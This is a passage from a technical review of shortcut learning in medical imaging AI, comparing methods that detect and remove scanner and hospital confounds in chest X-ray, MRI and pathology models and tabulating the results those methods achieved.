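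Some changes may also be invisible, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. The generator was trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one hospital in Boston. If sicker patients there had portable films, an edit that adds pneumonia might also add faint traces of a portable film. One control would be to pass films through the editor without requesting a disease and subtract the resulting change in score. This would remove the effect of changes common to all edits, but not the effect of a trace that appears only when pneumonia is added.

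RoentMod tests whether models confuse diseases with one another, but its results do not show whether they use signs of how the image was acquired. Adding a lesion would raise the combined predictor's score from 8% to 43% on a standard film and from 57% to 92% on a portable one. A developer could correctly conclude that the model responds to lesions but might overlook its dependence on the machine. Testing for that dependence requires changing the machine's trace in the image while leaving the lungs alone.

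Cooke and colleagues also used edited films for training. Their model had a higher AUC for pneumonia than an existing model trained on real NIH films, but the gain was smaller on CheXpert (from 0.525 to 0.549) than on NIH films (from 0.678 to 0.746). Each edited film had one added finding, and the new model tended to underestimate other findings when one was present. The edits had replaced an unwanted association between findings with a weaker one in the opposite direction.

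### Shuffling the pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, estimate how well a model will perform elsewhere without using any outside data. They randomly rearrange the pixels of each image, which destroys the anatomy but preserves how many pixels have each brightness. They then train a second model on the shuffled images and treat any success above chance as a sign of acquisition shortcuts. Their estimate for a new hospital is

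$$\text{AUC}_{\text{estimated}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

They applied the same idea to heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes, using 13 datasets in total. Some of the results were:

| Training data | Original AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated AUC elsewhere | Actual AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert chest X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
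| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the original AUC was 0.20 higher than the actual one, and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate was closer than the original AUC in 8 of 11 comparisons. But subtracting one AUC from another is only a rule of thumb, and the estimate for electrocardiograms was off by 0.18.

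The formula assumes that whatever a model can learn from shuffled images will fail elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the shuffled-image models on shuffled data from other sources. The average AUC was 0.52, so nearly everything these models had learned was unstable.

A stable shortcut would violate the assumption. Suppose the portable machine at the invented hospitals changes the film's brightness, and shuffling removes all evidence of the lesion. The shuffled AUC would be 0.80, so the formula would estimate the combined predictor's AUC at 0.58 (0.88 − 0.80 + 0.5). Its actual AUC would be 0.88 at another hospital with the same practice and 0.63 at the one that chooses the machine by coin toss. The shuffled model would detect the machine's trace, but the formula would wrongly predict that the combined predictor would fail at every new hospital.

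Shuffling tests can also wrongly flag disease as a shortcut, because fluid makes a lung whiter and pneumonia itself may change the distribution of brightness. Shuffling also destroys the texture of noise, so it can miss a trace that depends on that texture. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses structural traces that leave the brightness distribution unchanged, and that training across many institutions would not remove biases the institutions share.

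### Searching a model's embeddings

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit by Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts, most of which search a model's embeddings for a recorded attribute. The aim is to detect

$$I(E; A \mid Y) > 0$$

which means that the embedding $E$ gives information about the attribute $A$ among patients with the same label $Y$. This resembles the class-conditional check on a model's scores, applied to an earlier stage of the model.

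The medical experiments covered sex, age and race, so they provide no direct evidence about scanners. The results also show why one detection method is not enough. On simulated data without a shortcut, three of the methods always reported one. In real chest X-ray embeddings, simple classifiers could recover sex but not race, while several other methods flagged race. Cajas and colleagues interpret this as evidence that race is present in a less accessible form, but the methods that flagged most often included the three that always gave false positives on the simulated data.

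A hospital could use the toolkit with the X-ray machine as the attribute. A positive result would show only that the embedding contains information about the machine, which is likely for most models.

### Which tests can find a stable shortcut

Matching and masking can find a stable shortcut that a test at a new hospital would miss, because they separate the shortcut from the disease within one hospital's data.

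| Test | Can it detect reliance on a stable acquisition shortcut? |
|---|---|
| Matching or weighting | Yes, if the record includes the machine or a good proxy. Harder cases can cause a similar drop. |
| Hiding the diseased area | Yes, if the trace is visible elsewhere. The test does not identify its source. |
| Predicting an implausible label | No. It can show that a trace is readable, if the trace is related to that label. |
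| Adding a disease | No. It shows whether the model responds to the disease. |
| Changing only the machine's trace | Yes, if the edit leaves signs of disease unchanged. |
| Shuffling the pixels | No. It can reveal a trace in the brightness values, but the estimate treats every such trace as unstable. |
| Searching embeddings | No. It can show that the trace is present. |

Researchers cannot match cases with controls when the two groups do not overlap, as in the COVID-19 collections that took them from separate sources. They can still edit the images, and DeGrave and colleagues exposed a shortcut by swapping markers.

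## Training methods and their measured results

When a test shows that a model relies on which machine produced an image, developers can retrain it, but their options depend mainly on what the archive contains. An archive pooled from several hospitals usually records which hospital each image came from. Fewer archives record the machine, and very few contain images of the same patient or specimen from several machines.

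### Using only the hospital's name

IRM, the variance penalty and similar methods require only a label showing which hospital each image came from. They should remove shortcuts that vary between hospitals, but they cannot remove a stable one. On medical images, they have rarely beaten ordinary training (ERM) consistently.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven such methods. They trained networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested them on PadChest, the only one of their four collections from outside the United States. Some of the AUCs were:

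| Training method | Pneumonia | Average of eight labels |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| Variance penalty | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.855 |
| ERM, trained on PadChest itself | 0.841 | 0.894 |

CORAL pushes the features towards the same averages and covariances at every hospital, which is an approximate form of marginal invariance. It did best on pneumonia, but ERM's result varied by about 5 points between repeats, so the lead may be chance. The network trained on PadChest shows that there was plenty of room to improve. The results may be weak because the methods had only two training collections to compare.

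The same researchers also predicted deaths in intensive care from tabular records. As an artificial shortcut, they added a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in three training regions and for 90% in the test region. Adding the copy lowered ERM's AUC from about 0.87 to 0.305. IRM reached 0.347 and the best method 0.400, so all of them still relied heavily on the copy.

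Zhang and colleagues then chose between trained versions of each model using data from a fourth group of hospitals instead of the training regions. In this group, the shortcut was wrong half the time and therefore useless. ERM's score rose to 0.678 and IRM's to 0.733. Choosing models with data where the shortcut failed helped far more than switching from ERM to IRM.

*Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) appears to be the newest medical study to repeat the comparison. It trained models on mammograms from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus and tested them on mammograms from Egypt and Sweden. Carefully tuned ERM consistently outperformed IRM and the variance penalty.

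Other studies report conflicting results. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that both methods clearly improved on ERM in a benchmark of eye disease, although it also proposes an extension of IRM. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which IRM and CORAL were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than ERM on the Camelyon17 pathology dataset. *PhaseAT* (2026) reports 77.9% for ERM on the same dataset and about 81 to 82% for recent alternatives. Differences this large suggest that tuning and test design matter about as much as the choice of method.

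PhaseAT reached 85.7%. It breaks each image into waves of different sizes, shifts the waves' positions, and trains the network to give stable answers despite the shifts. Simpler alterations can also work well. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) tested 28 algorithms on tumour images, and the best was ERM with stain augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the training images.

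Altering training images could remove some stable shortcuts. For example, changing colours at random makes them less useful for predicting the disease, even if colour and disease are correlated at every hospital. But this method works only for shortcuts that the developer knows how to imitate, and changing colours can hide real signs of disease that depend on colour.

### Using a record of the confounder

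If the archive records which machine took each film, developers can remove the association between machine and disease from the training data without comparing hospitals. The simplest way is rebalancing, which shows the network rare combinations of machine and disease status more often and has the same effect as the weights that Makar and colleagues use. At the three invented hospitals with the same practice, the rare combinations are diseased patients on the standard machine and healthy patients on the portable machine. Showing each of these patients' films four times would make all four groups the same size.

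Rebalancing by repetition keeps every film, whereas the version that Compton and colleagues tested discarded some. However, a network may memorise films it sees repeatedly. Like weighting, rebalancing requires overlap.

Adversarial removal, which earlier sections described for hospital labels, can use labels for the recorded machine instead. If $\ell_1$ is the disease classifier's loss and $\ell_2$ is the machine classifier's loss, training adjusts the features to minimise $\ell_1 - \lambda\,\ell_2$.

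Another approach divides the features into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the confounder. Each part has its own classifier, and a penalty $D$ discourages the two parts from sharing information:

$$\min\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_1 + \ell_2) + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which measures whether pairs of images in a batch that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the two parts are independent. Another choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. MINE, a common way to estimate mutual information, trains an additional network.

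*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, by Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens, compares these methods on three datasets. In the first, networks classified handwritten digits as low or high, with the thickness of the writing as the shortcut. In the second, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the third, the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans. This shortcut was the closest of the three to a scanner trace, because the researchers simulated an acquisition trace with a filter that weakened detail of one size.

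In the main experiments, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The balanced test set had no association between them, and in the reversed set they disagreed 95% of the time. The AUCs on the medical images were:

| Method | Lung fluid, balanced | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
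| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Combining rebalancing with distance correlation gave the most consistent results, though for lung fluid it was hardly better than rebalancing alone. MINE without rebalancing came close to matching the combination, but it took 76 minutes to train on the eye scans, compared with 10 minutes for the combination.

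Rebalancing might help the penalties because it removes a conflict between them and accurate diagnosis. If sex and disease agree in 95% of the training images, even a perfect diagnosis predicts the patient's sex 95% of the time, so a penalty on shared information also penalizes correct diagnoses. After rebalancing, a correct diagnosis gives no information about sex. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MINE did well without rebalancing.

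Müller and Berens also measured how much information about the shortcut remained in the disease features. For the eye scans, a simple classifier could detect the filter 80% of the time after rebalancing alone, but only 55% after the combined method (50% is chance). Rebalancing reduced the network's reliance on the filter much more than it removed information about the filter from the features.

The methods helped more when the association was stronger. With the eye scans, they clearly beat ERM only once about 90 to 93% of the relevant training images followed the shortcut, and at 98% the best gained 40 to 50%. With lung fluid and sex, some methods already helped at 70 to 85%. A confounder as strong as the one at the invented hospitals might therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on how easily the network can detect it.

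These experiments are relevant to stable shortcuts because the association between shortcut and label was the same throughout the training data. The methods succeeded because they used information about which images had the shortcut. However, each experiment dealt with only one known shortcut, and Müller and Berens warn that a network may rely on another when it can no longer use the first.

### Several confounders at once

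*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual information penalty to several confounders. Its network has one group of features for the diagnosis and another for each confounder. The penalty discourages the diagnostic features from sharing information with the confounder features taken together. The method also adjusts the weight of each task during training, so that easy tasks such as recognising the source of a scan do not dominate.

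In one experiment, the network had to tell younger from older adults using a slice of a brain MRI scan. The two confounders were the person's sex and whether the scan came from a German or a British study. In each age group, 90% of the training scans came from one sex and one study. The results show both the benefit and the cost of removing a shortcut:

| Method | Accuracy, same associations as training | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, reversed |
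|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without the penalty | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |

MIMM-X did slightly better than rebalancing on the reversed set but worse on the balanced one. On data where the associations still held, it was 12 percentage points less accurate than the network without the penalty. A version without the task weights reached only 54% on the reversed set, so the result depends on the task weights as well as the penalty.

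On chest X-rays with sex and age as confounders, MIMM-X and rebalancing scored almost the same on the balanced set, at 76.5% and 76.4%. Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing more than tripled the number of brain scans the network had to process. Rebalancing also becomes harder with each added confounder. Three yes-or-no confounders and a yes-or-no diagnosis make 16 combinations, and some may contain few images or none. Rebalancing still performs well enough to be worth trying before a more complicated method.

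### Correcting measurements with ComBat

ComBat corrects measurements, such as the volumes of brain regions, before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. It represents measurement $v$ for person $j$ in batch $i$ as

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + x_{ij}^\top \beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is a baseline, $x_{ij}$ contains the person's recorded traits and $\beta_v$ their effects. The batch adds a shift $\gamma_{iv}$ and multiplies the remaining variation $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ by $\delta_{iv}$. After estimating these quantities, ComBat calculates

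$$y^{*}_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \alpha_v - x_{ij}^\top \beta_v - \gamma_{iv}}{\delta_{iv}} + \alpha_v + x_{ij}^\top \beta_v$$

The last two terms add back the baseline and the effects of the recorded traits. ComBat also combines information across measurements to make its estimates more stable in small batches.

The correction goes wrong if the batches differ in a way that $x$ does not include. Suppose that the three invented hospitals measure the whiteness of the lungs, that disease raises it by 10 points and that both machines measure it identically. Because 80% of patients on the portable machine have the disease and only 20% on the standard one do, the portable machine's average is 6 points higher. If the developer treats the machines as batches and leaves the diagnosis out of $x$, ComBat removes all 6 points as a machine effect. This weakens a sign of disease and makes a healthy patient's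 film score 6 points lower on the portable machine than on the standard one, although the two scores were the same before the correction.

Including the diagnosis solves the problem here because each machine has imaged both diseased and healthy patients. If all the diseased patients had portable films and all the healthy ones had standard films, the data could not show whether a 10-point difference between the groups came from the disease or the machine.

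Including the diagnosis also makes ComBat harder to use for new patients, because the formula requires $x$ and nobody knows their diagnosis yet. If the batches differ only by a shift, so that $\delta_{iv} = 1$, the formula reduces to subtracting $\gamma_{iv}$ and no longer requires $x$.

Treating each hospital as a batch, which is common, would leave the stable shortcut in place. ComBat would apply the same correction to all of a hospital's films, so the difference between its portable and standard films would remain.

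For MRI, developers can avoid some of this estimation by making scanners produce more similar images. Yang and colleagues describe open software that runs the same scanning instructions on machines from different manufacturers. In one test on two scanners, it reduced a measure of disagreement by 35 to 50% across brain regions. Nobody has tested this approach at scale, and it cannot help with images already taken.

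### Using several scans of one specimen

Developers can also train on rescanned slides. Paired scans of the same slide can teach a network to ignore a stable scanner trace, even if every hospital scans cancers on one make of scanner and healthy tissue on another.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, do this with a contrastive loss called ScanGen. A small network $h$ converts a foundation model's embeddings into new ones. If $x_m^{s}$ is specimen $m$ on scanner $s$, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

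$$(1-\alpha)\, d\big(h(x_m^{s_1}), h(x_m^{s_2})\big)^2 + \alpha \max\big(0,\; r - d\big(h(x_m^{s_1}), h(x_n^{s_1})\big)\big)^2$$

The first part of the loss pulls together the embeddings of scans of one specimen from two scanners. The second pushes apart the embeddings of different specimens from one scanner until they are at least $r$ apart. Without the second part, the network could minimize the first by giving every slide the same embedding.

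Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $r = 1$, two scans of one tumour are 0.3 apart, and two different tumours on one scanner are 0.2 apart. The loss is then 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.2. If training changes those distances to 0.1 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.026.

Carloni and colleagues used ScanGen while training models to predict from lung cancer slides whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects treatment. The mutation classifier learned from 1,144 public slides. A separate set of 323 specimens, each scanned on six scanners, provided the pairs and the test. Only 54 of these specimens trained the contrastive loss, and 224 made up the test set. The researchers measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners by the size of their average:

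| Foundation model | AUC without → with ScanGen | Disagreement without → with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 → 0.768 | 0.389 → 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 → 0.744 | 0.401 → 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 → 0.758 | 0.443 → 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 → 0.770 | 0.450 → 0.414 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.821 → 0.835 | 0.324 → 0.215 |

Disagreement fell for all five models, and the AUC rose slightly. With 224 specimens, chance could account for some of the smaller AUC gains. The measure of disagreement is also imperfect because the scores are log-odds, so a specimen with an average near zero (a probability near 50%) can have a very large ratio even if its scores barely change.

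The improvement depended on the variety of scanners used in training. Training with three scanner types improved agreement across all six scanners by 27%, and the gains levelled off at five types. Training with two similar Leica scanners helped least.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, by Alexandre Filiot and colleagues, describes training that changes the foundation model itself, so developers can then use it for many tasks. In July 2026 they reported results for ten models. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches formed clusters that partly matched the medical centres (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but not the presence of cancer (0.00). Afterwards, the clusters matched cancer (0.67) and not the centre (0.01), although none of the centres had supplied training data. The older Phikon model improved much less and still had a robustness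 index of only 0.24 on Camelyon.

It is unclear whether this method used paired scans. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports that, as of September, the July paper still did not describe its training method.

That November 2026 paper presents SPECTRA, an open method that uses the PLISM slides, with their 13 stains and seven scanners. For a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, the network has to find the matching patch among 900 from another combination. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and candidate $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant, the basic loss is

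$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising either does not help. A network that guessed at random would have a loss of about 6.8. SPECTRA leaves most of the foundation model unchanged and trains added components that total less than 5% of the model's size.

Five models appear in both papers, but the accuracy measures differ. Filiot and colleagues report an average score on 63 tasks from the Patho-Bench collection, and SPECTRA's results are average AUCs on 38 of its classification tasks.

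| Model | Robustness index, July method | Task score, July method | Robustness index, SPECTRA | Task AUC, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 0.47 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
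| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.70 |

Robustness rose without a loss of average accuracy, which is encouraging. But the SPECTRA researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so their gains on that index are somewhat optimistic. They also say their evidence does not measure diagnostic accuracy. The tasks test what a simple classifier can predict from the embeddings, such as mutations, rather than how a diagnostic product would perform in a clinic.

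SPECTRA made predicted probabilities less accurate on average for four of its seven models. It also lowered performance on one set of TCGA images in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, each code for the source of a tissue sample corresponds to one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can use traces of the institution to recognise the cancer. Removing this shortcut would lower accuracy on those images, but so would removing real signs of disease, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

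The stained pairs show neighbouring slices of tissue, so SPECTRA may also teach a model to ignore small but real differences.

### Tests in which the shortcut reverses

Many of these evaluations reverse the shortcut in the test data. This shows whether a model relies on the shortcut, but exaggerates the benefit of removing one that is stable. Replacing the combined predictor with the lesion-only one lowers accuracy by 5 points at the three invented hospitals and raises it by 25 at the hospital where staff choose the machine by coin toss. If the association reversed completely, so that staff used the portable machine for 20% of diseased patients and 80% of healthy ones, the same change would raise accuracy by 55 points, from 20% to 75%.

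Comparisons of methods that use only hospital identity also provide little evidence about stable shortcuts. Each artificial shortcut that Zhang and colleagues added had a different relation to the label in each training region. To test a method on stable shortcuts, researchers would have to keep the association between shortcut and label the same at every training hospital, then test the model on data where only the image acquisition changes. The ScanGen test nearly meets the second condition, because every specimen was imaged on every scanner.

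| Method | Information needed | Shortcuts it can remove | Measured result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM and variance penalty | Hospital | Some that vary between hospitals | No consistent gain over ERM on chest X-rays; worse than ERM on mammograms | Keep stable shortcuts |
| Stain augmentation | How stains vary | Stain colour, even if stable | Best of 28 algorithms on one set of tumour images | Misses traces it does not imitate |
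| Rebalancing | Confounder for each image | The recorded confounder, even if stable | AUC for drusen on balanced data rose from 0.92 to 0.96 | Needs overlap; leaves the trace readable |
| Adversarial removal | Confounder for each image | The recorded confounder, even if stable | Same AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.97 | May remove signs of disease that are correlated with the confounder |
| Rebalancing with distance correlation | Confounder for each image | The recorded confounder, even if stable | Same AUC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 | The network may use another shortcut |
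| MIMM-X | All the relevant confounders | Several recorded confounders, even if stable | Accuracy on balanced brain scans rose from 70% to 83% | Rebalancing reached 87% |
| ComBat | Batch and relevant traits | Shifts and changes of scale between batches | Removed batch effects in simulations that met its assumptions | Can remove disease when it is confounded with batch |
| ScanGen | Slides scanned on several scanners | Scanner traces, even if stable | Disagreement fell by 8 to 69%; AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.03 | Leaves traces of staining and tissue preparation |
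| July 2026 fine-tuning | Not disclosed | Traces of the medical centre | Average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 | Others cannot reproduce the training |
| SPECTRA | Matched tissue with several stains and scanners | Stain and scanner traces, even if stable | Robustness index rose by 0.05 to 0.37; AUC by 0.01 to 0.04 | Worse results on some TCGA images, for unknown reasons |
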